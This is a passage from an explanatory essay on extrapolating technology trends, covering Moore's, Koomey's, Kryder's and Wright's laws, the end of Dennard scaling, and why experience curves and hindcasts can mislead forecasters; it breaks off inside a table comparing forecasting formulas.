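Choosing which date to use for each chip can also improve the fit to Moore's law. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that 1983 might be the better date if shipments are used to judge when it was cheapest to make. With a two-year doubling time, moving a point by seven years changes its position relative to the trend line by a factor of 11.

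The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had used computing trends to argue that technological progress accelerates, replied to Tuomi in 2003 that growth was exponential whatever the exact doubling time. That is a reasonable defence of the law's form, but forecasters also need the rate. Growth over a decade is about 100-fold if the doubling time is 18 months, but less than fivefold if it is 54 months.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, also dispute the law's form. They studied transistors per unit area on Intel processors from 1959 to 2013 and found six waves of growth instead of one smooth exponential. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. A forecaster who extended the pace of a rise over a full 9.5-year cycle would have predicted 38-fold growth, when actual growth was nearer tenfold.

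However, six S-curves can fit many different datasets, because each has its own height, midpoint and duration, so a close fit to past data is not surprising. Burg and Ausubel also used the curves to make a forecast. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* reports that they thought another rise was due and that density might level off after one or two more. Their own data series could not test this, because Intel had stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes in 2014.

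### A law that became a plan

The semiconductor industry could influence the trend it was forecasting. Moore recalled in 2006 that companies had at first paid no explicit attention to their pace. They later noticed that a new generation of manufacturing technology arrived about every three years and doubled the density of components, and they tried to maintain that pace. The US Semiconductor Industry Association then made the three-year cycle a formal goal in its published roadmap.

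A shared timetable is useful because chipmakers depend on many suppliers. The makers of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, must begin work years before their customers need the machines, and must know that suitable materials will be ready at the same time. Companies also had a financial reason to keep up. Moore estimated that finished silicon had long sold for around a billion dollars an acre, so a company that fitted half as many transistors into the same area paid about twice as much for each.

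Once everyone knew the three-year pace, companies moved to two-year generations to get ahead of one another. Over a decade, this raises density growth from about tenfold to 32-fold. Publishing the trend helped speed it up. In 2002, Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, called Moore's law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into" (quoted in Laws).

Tuomi doubts that Moore's law drove anything. He credits unusual economic conditions, in which customers absorbed whatever the industry could make. Expectations and demand probably both played a part, since a roadmap is of little use without buyers, but expectations alone were clearly not enough. The most widely repeated version of the law had a doubling time of 18 months. The 2001 edition of the international roadmap adopted that version as its definition of Moore's law, but used a doubling time of three years for its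 near-term microprocessor forecasts.

A timetable also could not guarantee that an invention would arrive on schedule. The industry had expected to use extreme ultraviolet light for lithography as early as 2004. It was still waiting in 2015, when IEEE Spectrum described chipmakers printing the finest patterns in two passes, which took twice as long. Extreme ultraviolet machines entered use around 2020.

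### Why "2 nm" is not a length

Since the early 1990s, chipmakers have named each generation of manufacturing technology after a length. Each length was about 0.7 times the one before, because shrinking every dimension by that factor roughly halves the area of a circuit (0.7² = 0.49). According to *Moore's Law, past and future*, the names kept a stable relation to the length of the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, as long as transistors lay flat on the silicon.

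Around 2012, chipmakers began to replace the flat transistor with the finFET, whose channel stands up from the surface like a fin. No single length described the whole circuit any more, but companies kept naming new generations in nanometers. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* dates the break between names and dimensions to the 22 and 28 nm generations, and notes that Intel's "10 nm" is about as dense as the "7 nm" of its competitors TSMC and Samsung. Actual spacings are far larger than the names suggest. Semiconductor Digest describes a TSMC research device, intended for future generations, whose gates are 48 nm apart.

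A better measure is the metal pitch, the minimum distance between neighbouring wires, multiplied by the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. The product approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. *Moore's Law, past and future* plots this area for each generation since 1994. Up to 2002, density doubled every 2.2 years, close to Moore's revised rate. The pace slowed slightly until 2009, and the finFET then extended the trend for about another decade. The curve clearly levels off at the "2 nm" generation, which TSMC brought into volume production in late 2025.

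Chipmakers' own plans also show the slowdown. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, announced in April 2025 that its next full generation, A14, would have a logic density more than 20% higher than the "2 nm" generation and enter production in 2028. A14 stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm, so density would double if the generation names were real dimensions. A gain of 20% in about three years implies a doubling time of about 11 years. At the 1990s rate, density would have risen by nearly 160% over the same three years.

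The smaller steps in between do not change this trend. TSMC (2026) announced A13, a version of A14 that is due in 2029 and uses 6% less area. At that rate, density would again double in about 11 years. An improved version of the "2 nm" technology, due in 2028, adds only 2–3% to density.

At least one forecast of this slowdown was well timed. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports that a white paper for the 2016 edition of the roadmap's successor, published by the engineering association IEEE, predicted that these spacings would shrink only until about 2024. Unlike forecasts from fitted S-curves, this one relied on a geometric limit, the gate pitch below which a transistor has no room for its electrical contacts.

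Further gains in density will have to come mainly from building upwards. According to *Moore's Law, past and future*, the 2023 IEEE roadmap projects that chipmakers will place one transistor on top of another by 2031, which would roughly double density once. After that, it includes no further shrinking, only additional layers of circuits. A 2026 roadmap from the Belgian research institute imec is similar. Tom's Hardware reports that imec's roadmap keeps the gate pitch at 42 nm from the A10 generation to A5, even though the number in the name halves.

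The number of transistors in a product can still double about every two years, as Moore's law predicts. *Neuromorphic engineering* cites the rise from 2,300 transistors on an early microprocessor to 200 billion in a modern graphics processor as evidence that the law has held for more than half a century. At two years each, those roughly 26 doublings would take until late 2023. But many such processors now consist of several pieces of silicon in one package. TSMC currently makes packages with 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it plans to reach 14 times in 2028.

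That increase alone is about 2.5-fold in two years, faster than the doubling in Moore's revised law. Moore allowed for this route in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts. Shrinking transistors made each one cheaper, but each extra piece of silicon costs about as much and uses about as much power as the one before.

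## Power, clock speed and energy use: trends that ended while transistor counts rose

For about thirty years, chips got faster as their transistors became smaller and more numerous. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained how smaller transistors could run faster without overheating, and engineers call their rules Dennard scaling. The rules stopped holding in the mid-2000s. Transistor counts kept rising, but clock speed, which had doubled about every two years, almost stopped increasing.

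### Dennard scaling step by step

A transistor in a processor is a switch. A voltage on its gate opens a channel in the silicon below, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. The gate stores charge like a capacitor, so switching the transistor uses energy. Dennard proposed dividing every length, including the insulator's thickness, and every voltage by the same factor k.

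The gate's capacitance C is proportional to its area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. The electric field (voltage divided by length) does not change, so charges move through the channel at the same speed as before. But the channel is narrower, so the current I falls by k. The switching time is the charge on the gate, C·V, divided by the current:

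t = C·V/I, which changes by (1/k)·(1/k)/(1/k) = 1/k

The clock speed f can therefore rise by k. Each switch uses energy proportional to C·V², which falls by k³. A transistor's power is that energy times the number of switches per second:

P = C·V²·f, which changes by (1/k)·(1/k²)·k = 1/k²

Each transistor uses 1/k² as much power as before and occupies 1/k² of its old area, so k² times as many fit in the same space while power per unit area stays constant.

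The table shows one generation, with k at about 1.4. Its last column uses the assumption in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) that clock speed still rises by k when the voltage stays fixed.

| Quantity | Voltage falls with length | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
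| Energy per switch | × 0.35 | × 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

Real chips never followed the ideal exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that chipmakers kept the supply at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had just moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly while it switches and used about a tenth of the power of its predecessor. Once rising power use had cancelled out that saving, they began to lower the voltage in step with transistor size.

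### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, V_th. Below the threshold some current still leaks through:

leakage ∝ e^(−V_th/(m·v_T))

Here m is a constant slightly above 1, and v_T is the thermal voltage, about 0.026 volts at room temperature. The thermal voltage depends only on temperature, so it does not shrink with the transistor. According to Dennard and colleagues, lowering the threshold voltage by about 0.1 volts in a hot chip increases leakage tenfold. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.28 volts, one generation's reduction, would therefore increase leakage about 16-fold.

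Once the threshold voltage could no longer be lowered, the supply voltage could barely be lowered either, because a transistor slows down as the gap between the two narrows. Horowitz and colleagues found that the supply voltage had followed a rule of 10 volts per micrometre of feature size, down to 1.3 volts at the 130 nm generation. After that it barely changed. At 90 nm, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage already made up a significant part of a fast chip's power. Dennard and colleagues calculated that lowering both voltages further would increase total power at a given performance.

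A second leak came from the insulator, which had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. Engineers solved that problem by using a different material, and in 2007 Intel began selling chips with the new insulator. The thermal voltage doesn't depend on the material, but cooling a chip far below room temperature would lower it, an option Dennard and colleagues considered.

When Dennard scaling ended depends on which part of it one looks at. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* puts the end at around 2000, when voltages were about to stall. Other accounts put it between about 2005 and 2007, after clock speeds had levelled off.

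### Clock speed

The IBM PC of 1981 ran at about 5 MHz, or five million clock ticks a second, and processors reached about 2 GHz in 2000. That is a 400-fold rise in 19 years, or a doubling every 2.2 years. Clock speeds then levelled off at around 3.5 GHz in the early 2000s, and the fastest processors have since stayed between about 4 and 6 GHz. At the earlier pace, they would have reached 47 GHz in 2010.

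Smaller transistors had supplied only about half of the growth in clock speed. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, splits the doubling in each generation into a 1.4-fold gain from faster transistors and a 1.4-fold gain from doing less work per clock cycle. The second gain was close to its limit, since a processor core needs a cycle of at least 14 to 16 basic gate delays to do anything useful. Shortening the cycle this way also produced heat that Dennard's rules did not allow for. Horowitz and colleagues give it as a principal reason power per unit area had risen 30-fold while voltages were falling.

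Intel reached the limit in 2004. TechSpot reports that an early sample of Intel's planned Tejas processor consumed 150 watts at 2.8 GHz, against 84 watts for an existing Pentium 4 at the same speed. Intel cancelled Tejas that May. It then dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4, when its fastest chip ran at 3.6 GHz. Silicon Semiconductor saw this as a further sign that scaling was breaking down.

The industry's own forecast missed this by a wide margin. The foreword to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) describes the document as predicting the main trends for 15 years ahead. Kahng, who chaired its design group, presented these clock speeds from it:

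| Year | Clock speed in the 2001 roadmap |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz |

The roadmap's figure for 2016 was roughly five to seven times too high, even though the roadmap had already lengthened the doubling time from two years to three, and later to about five. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" as a tension in the roadmap, so some of the figures were partly targets.

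The same presentation shows why the projected clock speeds were out of reach. To keep transistors getting faster, the roadmap planned to lower their threshold voltage from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2016, about a ninth of the thermal voltage. Such a transistor would barely turn off. The roadmap projected that leakage would rise a thousandfold over the same period, and the plan depended on future inventions to deal with it. The 2007 edition cut projected growth in clock speed to about 8% a year and gave a cap on total power as an additional reason.

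### More cores and specialised chips

Chipmakers used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, and slower cores can run at a lower voltage. In measurements by Dennard and colleagues, energy per operation varied as voltage to the power of 2.5, so a 20% cut in voltage saved about 43% of the energy. They projected that two further generations would allow four times as many cores in the same total power, each about 32% faster. Total output would rise 5.3-fold, compared with eightfold under ideal Dennard scaling.

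Only work that a programmer can divide among cores gets the full gain. If a fraction s of a program has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by

1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

This is Amdahl's law. With s at 10%, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores makes it more than ten times faster. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that recent designs have 16, 32 or more cores, and that older software written for one core has to change to benefit from them. Faster clocks had sped up old programs without changes.

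Additional cores also use power. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that multicore chips would reach a limit on whole-chip power within a few years, and recommended circuits designed for particular applications. Graphics processors and other AI chips are specialized in this way. They devote most of their area to performing the same few operations in parallel, which suits training neural networks.

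### Koomey's law

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of computations per unit of energy, for computers running at full output, had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s. Koomey later re-examined the same data and found that the doubling time after 2000 was about 2.6 years. The slowdown was therefore already in the data when the law was published, but fitting a single trend line to six decades obscured it.

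Over ten years, the two rates give

2^(10/1.57) ≈ 83 and 2^(10/2.6) ≈ 14

so a forecast that kept the old rate would be nearly six times too high after a decade and 33 times too high after two. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD, writing in Electronic Design in 2016, give the gains as 100-fold and 16-fold, because they round the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years.

Later data support the slower rate. AMD's figures for 2008 to 2016 almost exactly matched Koomey's revised trend. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best supercomputer efficiency rose from 4.5 billion calculations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023. That also works out to a doubling about every 2.6 years.

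Dennard's rules roughly account for the change. Under ideal scaling, energy per switch falls by a factor of 2.8 each generation, so efficiency doubles every 1.3 years if generations arrive two years apart and every two years if they arrive three years apart. The old doubling time of 1.57 years lies between these. With a fixed voltage and two-year generations, efficiency would double every four years. The measured doubling time was shorter, so designers must have found much of the gain elsewhere. Dennard scaling also cannot explain all of the earlier trend, which began before anyone had built a transistor.

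Naffziger and Koomey also proposed a different measure, efficiency in typical use. Most computers run at full output only 1–2% of the time, so better sleep modes save a lot of energy. In AMD's laptops, typical-use efficiency doubled every 1.7 years between 2008 and 2016, almost the old pace. The measure is reasonable for laptops, but these gains do not mean that the original law still held, and Naffziger and Koomey expected them to shrink as idle power approached zero. The measure is also of little use for chips that train AI models near full load for weeks.

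The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved faster than the post-2000 trend. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that it doubles every two years, or rises 32-fold in a decade. The most efficient chip performs 2.1 trillion operations per joule, but this figure is not comparable with those in supercomputer rankings, because it is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the minimum energy for current chip technology at around 100 femtojoules per operation, or 10 trillion operations per joule. If that limit applies to 16-bit arithmetic, the efficiency of AI chips could double only a little more than twice after 2024, which would take four to five years at the recent pace. Less precise arithmetic could extend the trend, but it would change what counts as an operation.

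Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power required to train the leading models was doubling every year as of 2025. Combined with a 40% yearly improvement in efficiency, that allows 2.8 times as many operations per second each year. About a third of that growth, counted in doublings, comes from efficiency. If efficiency stopped improving, developers would need 2.8 times as much power each year to keep the same pace.

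### Kryder's law

In 2005, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* drew attention to an even faster trend, the growth in the number of bits a hard disk stores per square inch. The article profiled the engineer Mark Kryder, and the trend became known by his name. The growth rates below are calculated from densities at five dates and a rough figure for 1990.

| Period | Bits per square inch | Growth per year | Doubling time |
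|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 2,000 to 780,000 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 1971–1990 | 780,000 to 100 million | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 1990–2005 | 100 million to 100 billion | 58% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2014 | 100 billion to 1 trillion | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 2014–2021 | 1 trillion to about 1.1 trillion | About 1% | Decades |

Growth in hard-disk density sped up in the 1990s. The Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* credits this largely to magnetoresistive read heads, which can detect weaker magnetic fields. A forecaster in 1990 who extended the trend of the previous 19 years would have predicted 4.6 billion bits per square inch for 2005. The actual density was about 22 times as high.

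Forecasts made during the boom were instead too high. Grochowski (2003) reported that density was doubling every year and had risen 35-million-fold since 1956, to about 70 billion bits. Eleven more years of annual doubling would have given 143 trillion bits in 2014. According to StorageNewsletter, commercial drives reached 1 trillion that April. Growth at the 1956 to 2003 average of about 45% a year would have given 4 trillion, still too high but far closer.

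Kryder projected in 2009 that if disk density kept growing at 40% a year, a small drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn) found that density grew only 14% a year from 2008 to 2016, and that growth was still slowing. Over the eleven years of Kryder's forecast, density would increase about 40-fold at 40% a year but only about fourfold at 14%.

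Hard drive capacity also kept rising even as recording density nearly stalled. Tom's Hardware reports that capacity doubled from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 in 2021 while density hardly grew. Manufacturers added capacity partly by fitting more disks into each drive, which raises costs in a way that denser recording did not.

### An input that outlived its benefit

Buyers wanted computing speed, and transistor counts were an input to it. A forecaster in 2000 who used Moore's law to predict clock speed could have been right about transistor counts for the next decade and wrong about speed by a factor of more than ten. Both had followed close to straight lines on a logarithmic chart, so the data did not reveal that the link between them depended on falling voltage. Predicting speed from transistor counts, or an AI model's success on tasks from its loss, therefore requires evidence that the link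 will hold as well as evidence that the first trend will continue.

In this case, the physics gave reason to expect trouble. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* traces the warning to Dennard's 1974 paper, which notes that leakage below the threshold "does not scale as desired". A 1995 paper that Dennard co-wrote examined both kinds of leakage and concluded that they would cause relatively little trouble up to 2004. Its guidelines ended that year, so the match with the date of Intel's cancellations is partly luck.

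Engineers who knew the limit could not tell whether someone would find a way around it. CMOS had ended an earlier power crisis, and a new insulator would soon stop the tunnelling. A standard textbook on chip design warned in 1995 that power was becoming the dominant concern again, with no new technology in sight to relieve it. The 2003 edition still carried the warning. Intel gave up on 4 GHz in 2004, so a reader who expected clock speeds to stall in 1995 would have been nearly a decade early.

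## Cost and cumulative production: experience curves

An experience curve, such as Wright's law, relates progress to cumulative production, whereas Moore's law and Kryder's law relate it to time. Governments rely on experience curves when they subsidise a young industry in the hope that extra production now will make the product cheap later. The policy works only if production causes the fall in cost. A close fit between production and cost doesn't prove causation, and economists have spent decades trying to find out how much costs would have fallen without the extra production.

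### Wright's aircraft

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of how the cost of an aircraft fell as a factory built more of them. The graphs looked straight on logarithmic axes. Although Wright had collected data for years, one of his series covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, suggests that the mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane inspired him.

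Wright's equation, as dos Reis gives it in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, is

ȳ = a·x^(−b)

where x is the number of aircraft built so far, ȳ is the average labour per aircraft over all of them, a is the labour for the first one, and b sets the rate of improvement. Total labour is then x·ȳ = a·x^(1−b), and differentiating gives the labour for the latest aircraft, roughly (1 − b)·a·x^(−b). With b at 0.32, the latest aircraft takes about 68% as much labour as the average one, and the two lines run parallel on logarithmic axes. It therefore makes little difference to the exponent which of them an analyst plots. Much later work uses the cost of the latest unit, with ω = −b as the exponent. A given learning rate corresponds to

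ω = log₂(1 − learning rate)

| Learning rate | Exponent ω | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | 35% of the start |
| 20% | −0.32 | 11% |
| 30% | −0.51 | 3% |

Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, ten of them reduce it to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of its starting level. If the reduction per doubling falls to 10% after the first five, cost ends at 0.8⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 19%, which is 80% above the original forecast. Doublings also get harder, because each one requires making as many units as the industry has made so far.

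Between 1930 and 1950, the most popular assumption was a learning rate of 20%, but dos Reis describes a government study that concluded 30% suited wartime aircraft better. In shipbuilding, the rate varied more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard. That suggests management quality mattered, and is a reason to doubt that a technology has one learning rate of its own.

### Experience, scale and equipment

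Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, as Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. He thought workers became more proficient, but he also wrote that larger orders spread machine setup time over more aircraft, and that better tools and standard procedures let less skilled workers do the job.

Mishina observes that these reasons match, almost point for point, the ones Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of a pin factory. Smith was explaining the benefits of a high rate of output, whereas Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units ever made. The rate and the total rise together in a growing factory, so the same data can support either explanation.

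Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle is a useful test of experience curves because its output fell as well as rose. Aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. An experience curve fitted to the whole programme gives a learning rate of 28% and accounts for 92% of the variation. But Boeing began converting the plant to another bomber in April 1944, and by December labour per B-17 had risen to 21,357 hours, 39% above its lowest point. Wright's law predicted a further fall, because cumulative production was still growing. R² was high despite this failure because the earlier improvement was so much larger.

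Gains from new equipment can also be mistaken for learning. Labour per Liberty ship, a standard wartime cargo vessel, fell by more than half between December 1941 and April 1943. In 1965 an economist credited this to workers and organisations learning from experience. According to Lafond and colleagues, better data on the shipyards' capital later showed that most of the improvement came from additional equipment. The difference might not matter to a forecaster as long as investment keeps pace with output, but a government that orders more ships without paying for new cranes should expect much less improvement.

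### Why Wright's law and Moore's law look the same

As Sahal pointed out, Wright's law and an exponential trend in time describe the same costs when cumulative production grows steadily. If ln x rises by r each year, ln cost changes each year by

μ = ω·r

If an industry has a learning rate of 20% and its cumulative production grows by 30% a year, then ω is −0.322 and r is ln 1.3, or 0.262, so μ is −0.084 and cost falls by about 8% a year. A 20% learning rate and an 8% annual decline would both fit this industry's data perfectly.

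Wright's law and a time trend give different forecasts only when the growth rate of cumulative production changes. If that growth slows to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by 3% a year and reach 74% of its present level in a decade, while extending the time trend gives 43% of its present level.

One might hope that ordinary booms and slumps would reveal which law is right, but adding up production over many years smooths them out. Lafond and colleagues give an approximation for production that grows at an average rate r with random fluctuations of standard deviation σ. The growth of cumulative production then fluctuates by only about

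σ·√tanh(r/2)

If production grows by an average of 10% a year with a volatility of 20%, the growth rate of cumulative production has a volatility of about 4.5%. So the logarithm of cumulative production stays close to a straight line over time even when production is erratic.

A regression on both time and cumulative production therefore gives unstable estimates. This hardly matters for a forecast that assumes growth will continue as before, and the two laws are about equally accurate in hindcasts, but it does matter for any decision that would change production.

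### How demand creates a false learning rate

Cause can also run from cost to production. When a product becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, and cumulative production rises faster. William Nordhaus built this into a simple model as part of a critique of climate-policy models that rely on experience curves, *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). It has one equation for cost and one for demand:

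cost = c₀·x^(−b)·e^(−at)

demand = D₀·cost^(−ε)·e^(dt)

The constant b is the true effect of experience, and a is the rate at which cost would fall without any. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and it also rises by ε% for each 1% fall in cost. If everything grows exponentially, an analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will measure the exponent

ω = −(a + b·d)/(d + a·ε)

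This exponent equals −b only if a is zero, meaning that experience is the sole cause of progress. Suppose the true learning rate is 10% (b = 0.15), cost also falls by 3% a year for other reasons, demand grows by 10% a year independently of cost, and ε is 1. The measured exponent is then −0.045/0.13, or −0.35, which an analyst would read as a learning rate of 21%, about twice the true rate.

The error can account for the entire estimated learning rate. If b and d are both zero, experience has no effect and demand grows only because the product gets cheaper. The formula then reduces to −1/ε. With ε at 3, an industry that learned nothing from production would appear to have a learning rate of 21%, almost exactly the rate many studies report. Those studies may still be right, but a plausible learning rate is not evidence of learning.

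Adding a time trend to the regression should in principle correct the bias, but cumulative production grows so smoothly that its effect is hard to separate from the trend. Lafond and colleagues report that, in Nordhaus's own data, adding a trend changed some estimated exponents by more than a factor of ten, and many fell far outside any believable range.

### The Second World War as an experiment

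To separate the two effects, researchers need an industry whose production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues studied American arms production, where orders depended on military need. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and an official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production then levelled off and fell, which weakened the usual correlation between experience and time. It was between 59% and 86% in the three datasets, while an earlier study of the chemical industry had found correlations above 90% among the same kinds of variables.

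The researchers estimated how much cost fell as experience increased and how much it fell each month regardless of experience. The table shows their exponents as learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
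| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In each dataset, the simple experience curve overstated the effect of experience, but some effect remained after the correction. Attributing the whole fall in cost to production would have overstated its contribution by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.

The labour data are the most convincing. They contain about 2,800 monthly changes, and the estimated effect of experience barely moved when the researchers gave each product its own time trend. The same test made the effect disappear in the contract prices. Those prices may also have followed Wright's law partly because officials expected them to. Wright ran American aircraft production during the war, and government negotiators often used his law to predict a contractor's costs. Factory labour hours are much less susceptible to this influence.

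The researchers also had to estimate how many units each industry had made before the war, because doublings of total production can't be counted without a starting total. Under other assumptions, time often accounted for a larger share of the fall in costs, though never more than about 70% in any case they considered plausible. They had no monthly figures for research spending, which probably rose along with production, so some of the effect that the regressions attributed to experience may have come from research. Wartime factories also mostly built fixed designs in huge numbers, while a modern industry replaces its designs every few years. The study is good evidence that a large order can lower costs, but weaker evidence for how far a subsidy would lower the cost of a particular product today, because the effect varied widely even among weapons.

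### Solar modules, nuclear power and coal

The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and a satellite launched in 1958 made the first practical use of solar cells. Farmer and Lafond report that solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper by 2013, while the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants rose two- to threefold. For several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear electricity costs were too low by a factor of about three.

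The solar and nuclear figures are not quite comparable, because a module is only one part of a solar installation, and the cost of the rest has fallen more slowly, while the nuclear figures cover the whole cost of generating electricity. But no choice of units would explain why the two technologies' costs moved in opposite directions. Nuclear power had a negative learning rate, with cost rising as the industry gained experience. Wright's formula can describe this with a positive exponent, but a forecaster in 1960 could not have used the formula to predict the sign. The sign also doesn't depend on the technology alone. Atouife and Jenkins cite South Korea as a country that did learn to build reactors more cheaply.

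Coal shows what happens when a technology depends on a commodity. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, split the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006 into its parts:

cost = operations + (coal price + transport)/(energy content × efficiency) + construction

The earliest coal plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years, which greatly reduced the fuel needed, and then levelled off at 32–34%. Physical limits explain much of the plateau. The steam cycle in a typical plant could convert at most about 46% of the energy, and losses in the boiler, turbine and generator reduce that by about 30%, to about 32%. Engineers could still raise the steam's temperature and pressure, but the gains were shrinking and the stronger materials were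 expensive. Construction costs fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose until 1990, partly because plants had to add pollution controls.

The price of coal has no long-run trend. McNerney and colleagues' explanation is that if traders could foresee a steady fall in a commodity's price, they could profit from it, and their trades would remove the pattern. With efficiency no longer rising, the coal price sets a floor under the cost of electricity. Cheaper construction could bring the total cost down towards that floor but not below it. An experience curve fitted to the decades of rising efficiency would have had no floor, since x^ω keeps falling towards zero as production continues.

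### Why some technologies learn faster

A model of trial and error can produce Wright's law without assuming it. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a product as a set of components that affect one another. At each step, an engineer picks a component at random and tries new random costs for it and for every component it affects. The engineer keeps the new costs only if their total is lower than before.

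With a single component whose cost c lies between 0 and 1, the chance that a random new cost is lower than the present one is c. When it is lower, the average saving is c/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected progress per attempt:

dc/dt = −c²/2

The solution falls in proportion to 1/t, a power law. Improvements come less often as the product gets cheaper, because fewer of the random alternatives are better. If each component affects d components, counting itself, the exponent becomes

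ω = −1/(γ·d)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a component. With γ at 1, a component that affects nothing else gives a learning rate of 50% per doubling of attempts. If each affects three, the rate is 21%, and if each affects ten, it is 7%. Interconnection slows progress because an engineer must find a change that suits the entire group. The total number of components does not alter the long-run rate.

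In real designs, some components are more interconnected than others, and the model suggests that this can make a cost curve erratic. A component that can change only along with many others rarely improves, so it comes to make up most of the cost. Progress then stalls for long periods and jumps when someone improves that component. An observer would see several trend breaks, even though the underlying process had not changed.

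The model measures progress by the number of attempts to improve a product, so it yields Wright's law only if attempts rise in proportion to output. It also cannot explain nuclear power, because engineers in the model reject every change that raises cost, while regulators and builders of real plants sometimes have to accept such changes. Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt argued in 2020 that learning depends on customisation as well as design complexity. A factory can make the same solar module for buyers anywhere, and each improvement applies to every later unit. A nuclear plant is complex, and its builders must also adapt it to a site and to national rules, so much of what they learn on one project may not carry over to the next.

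Many products combine both kinds of work. Atouife and Jenkins divide the cost of a hydrogen plant into the factory-made electrolyser stack, the supporting equipment, and the engineering and construction on site. Stack makers can learn from production anywhere in the world, as makers of solar modules and battery packs have. Construction crews learn mainly from projects in their own region, under local labour markets and permit rules. For example, installation and other non-hardware costs for rooftop solar remain much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

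Even for the stack alone, the forecaster has to decide whose production to count. One type of stack uses mostly cheap materials such as nickel, while another needs platinum, iridium and a coated membrane. If factories built only the nickel type, a shared experience curve would still predict cheaper platinum stacks, while separate curves would predict no progress for them. Trade barriers could also limit how much Chinese and Western manufacturers learn from each other, and the forecaster has to decide in advance how much knowledge they will share.

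The
 experience curve also bends when a plant's total cost combines parts whose costs fall at different rates. Suppose the stack makes up 40% of the cost and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, while the remaining 60% gets 5% cheaper (both rates are invented for illustration). The first doubling reduces the total by 11%. After ten doublings at the same rates, the stack makes up only about a tenth of the total, and the next doubling saves less than 7%. A forecaster who assumed an 11% reduction every time would expect the plant to cost 31% of the original after ten doublings, but it would actually cost 40%.

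## How far extrapolations miss: tests on past data

The history of a single technology law can show that it failed, but not how large an error to expect from the next forecast. Estimating that error requires many forecasts made by the same rule, and hindcasts can supply thousands. To hindcast, researchers pick a past starting year, forecast every later year on record, then move the starting year forward by one and repeat.

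If each fit needs six years of data, a ten-year cost series allows ten forecasts: four from the sixth year, three from the seventh, two from the eighth and one from the ninth. Researchers measure the errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the actual cost counts the same as a forecast of half.

### Six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six formulas, fitting each to all the data before the starting year.

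| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
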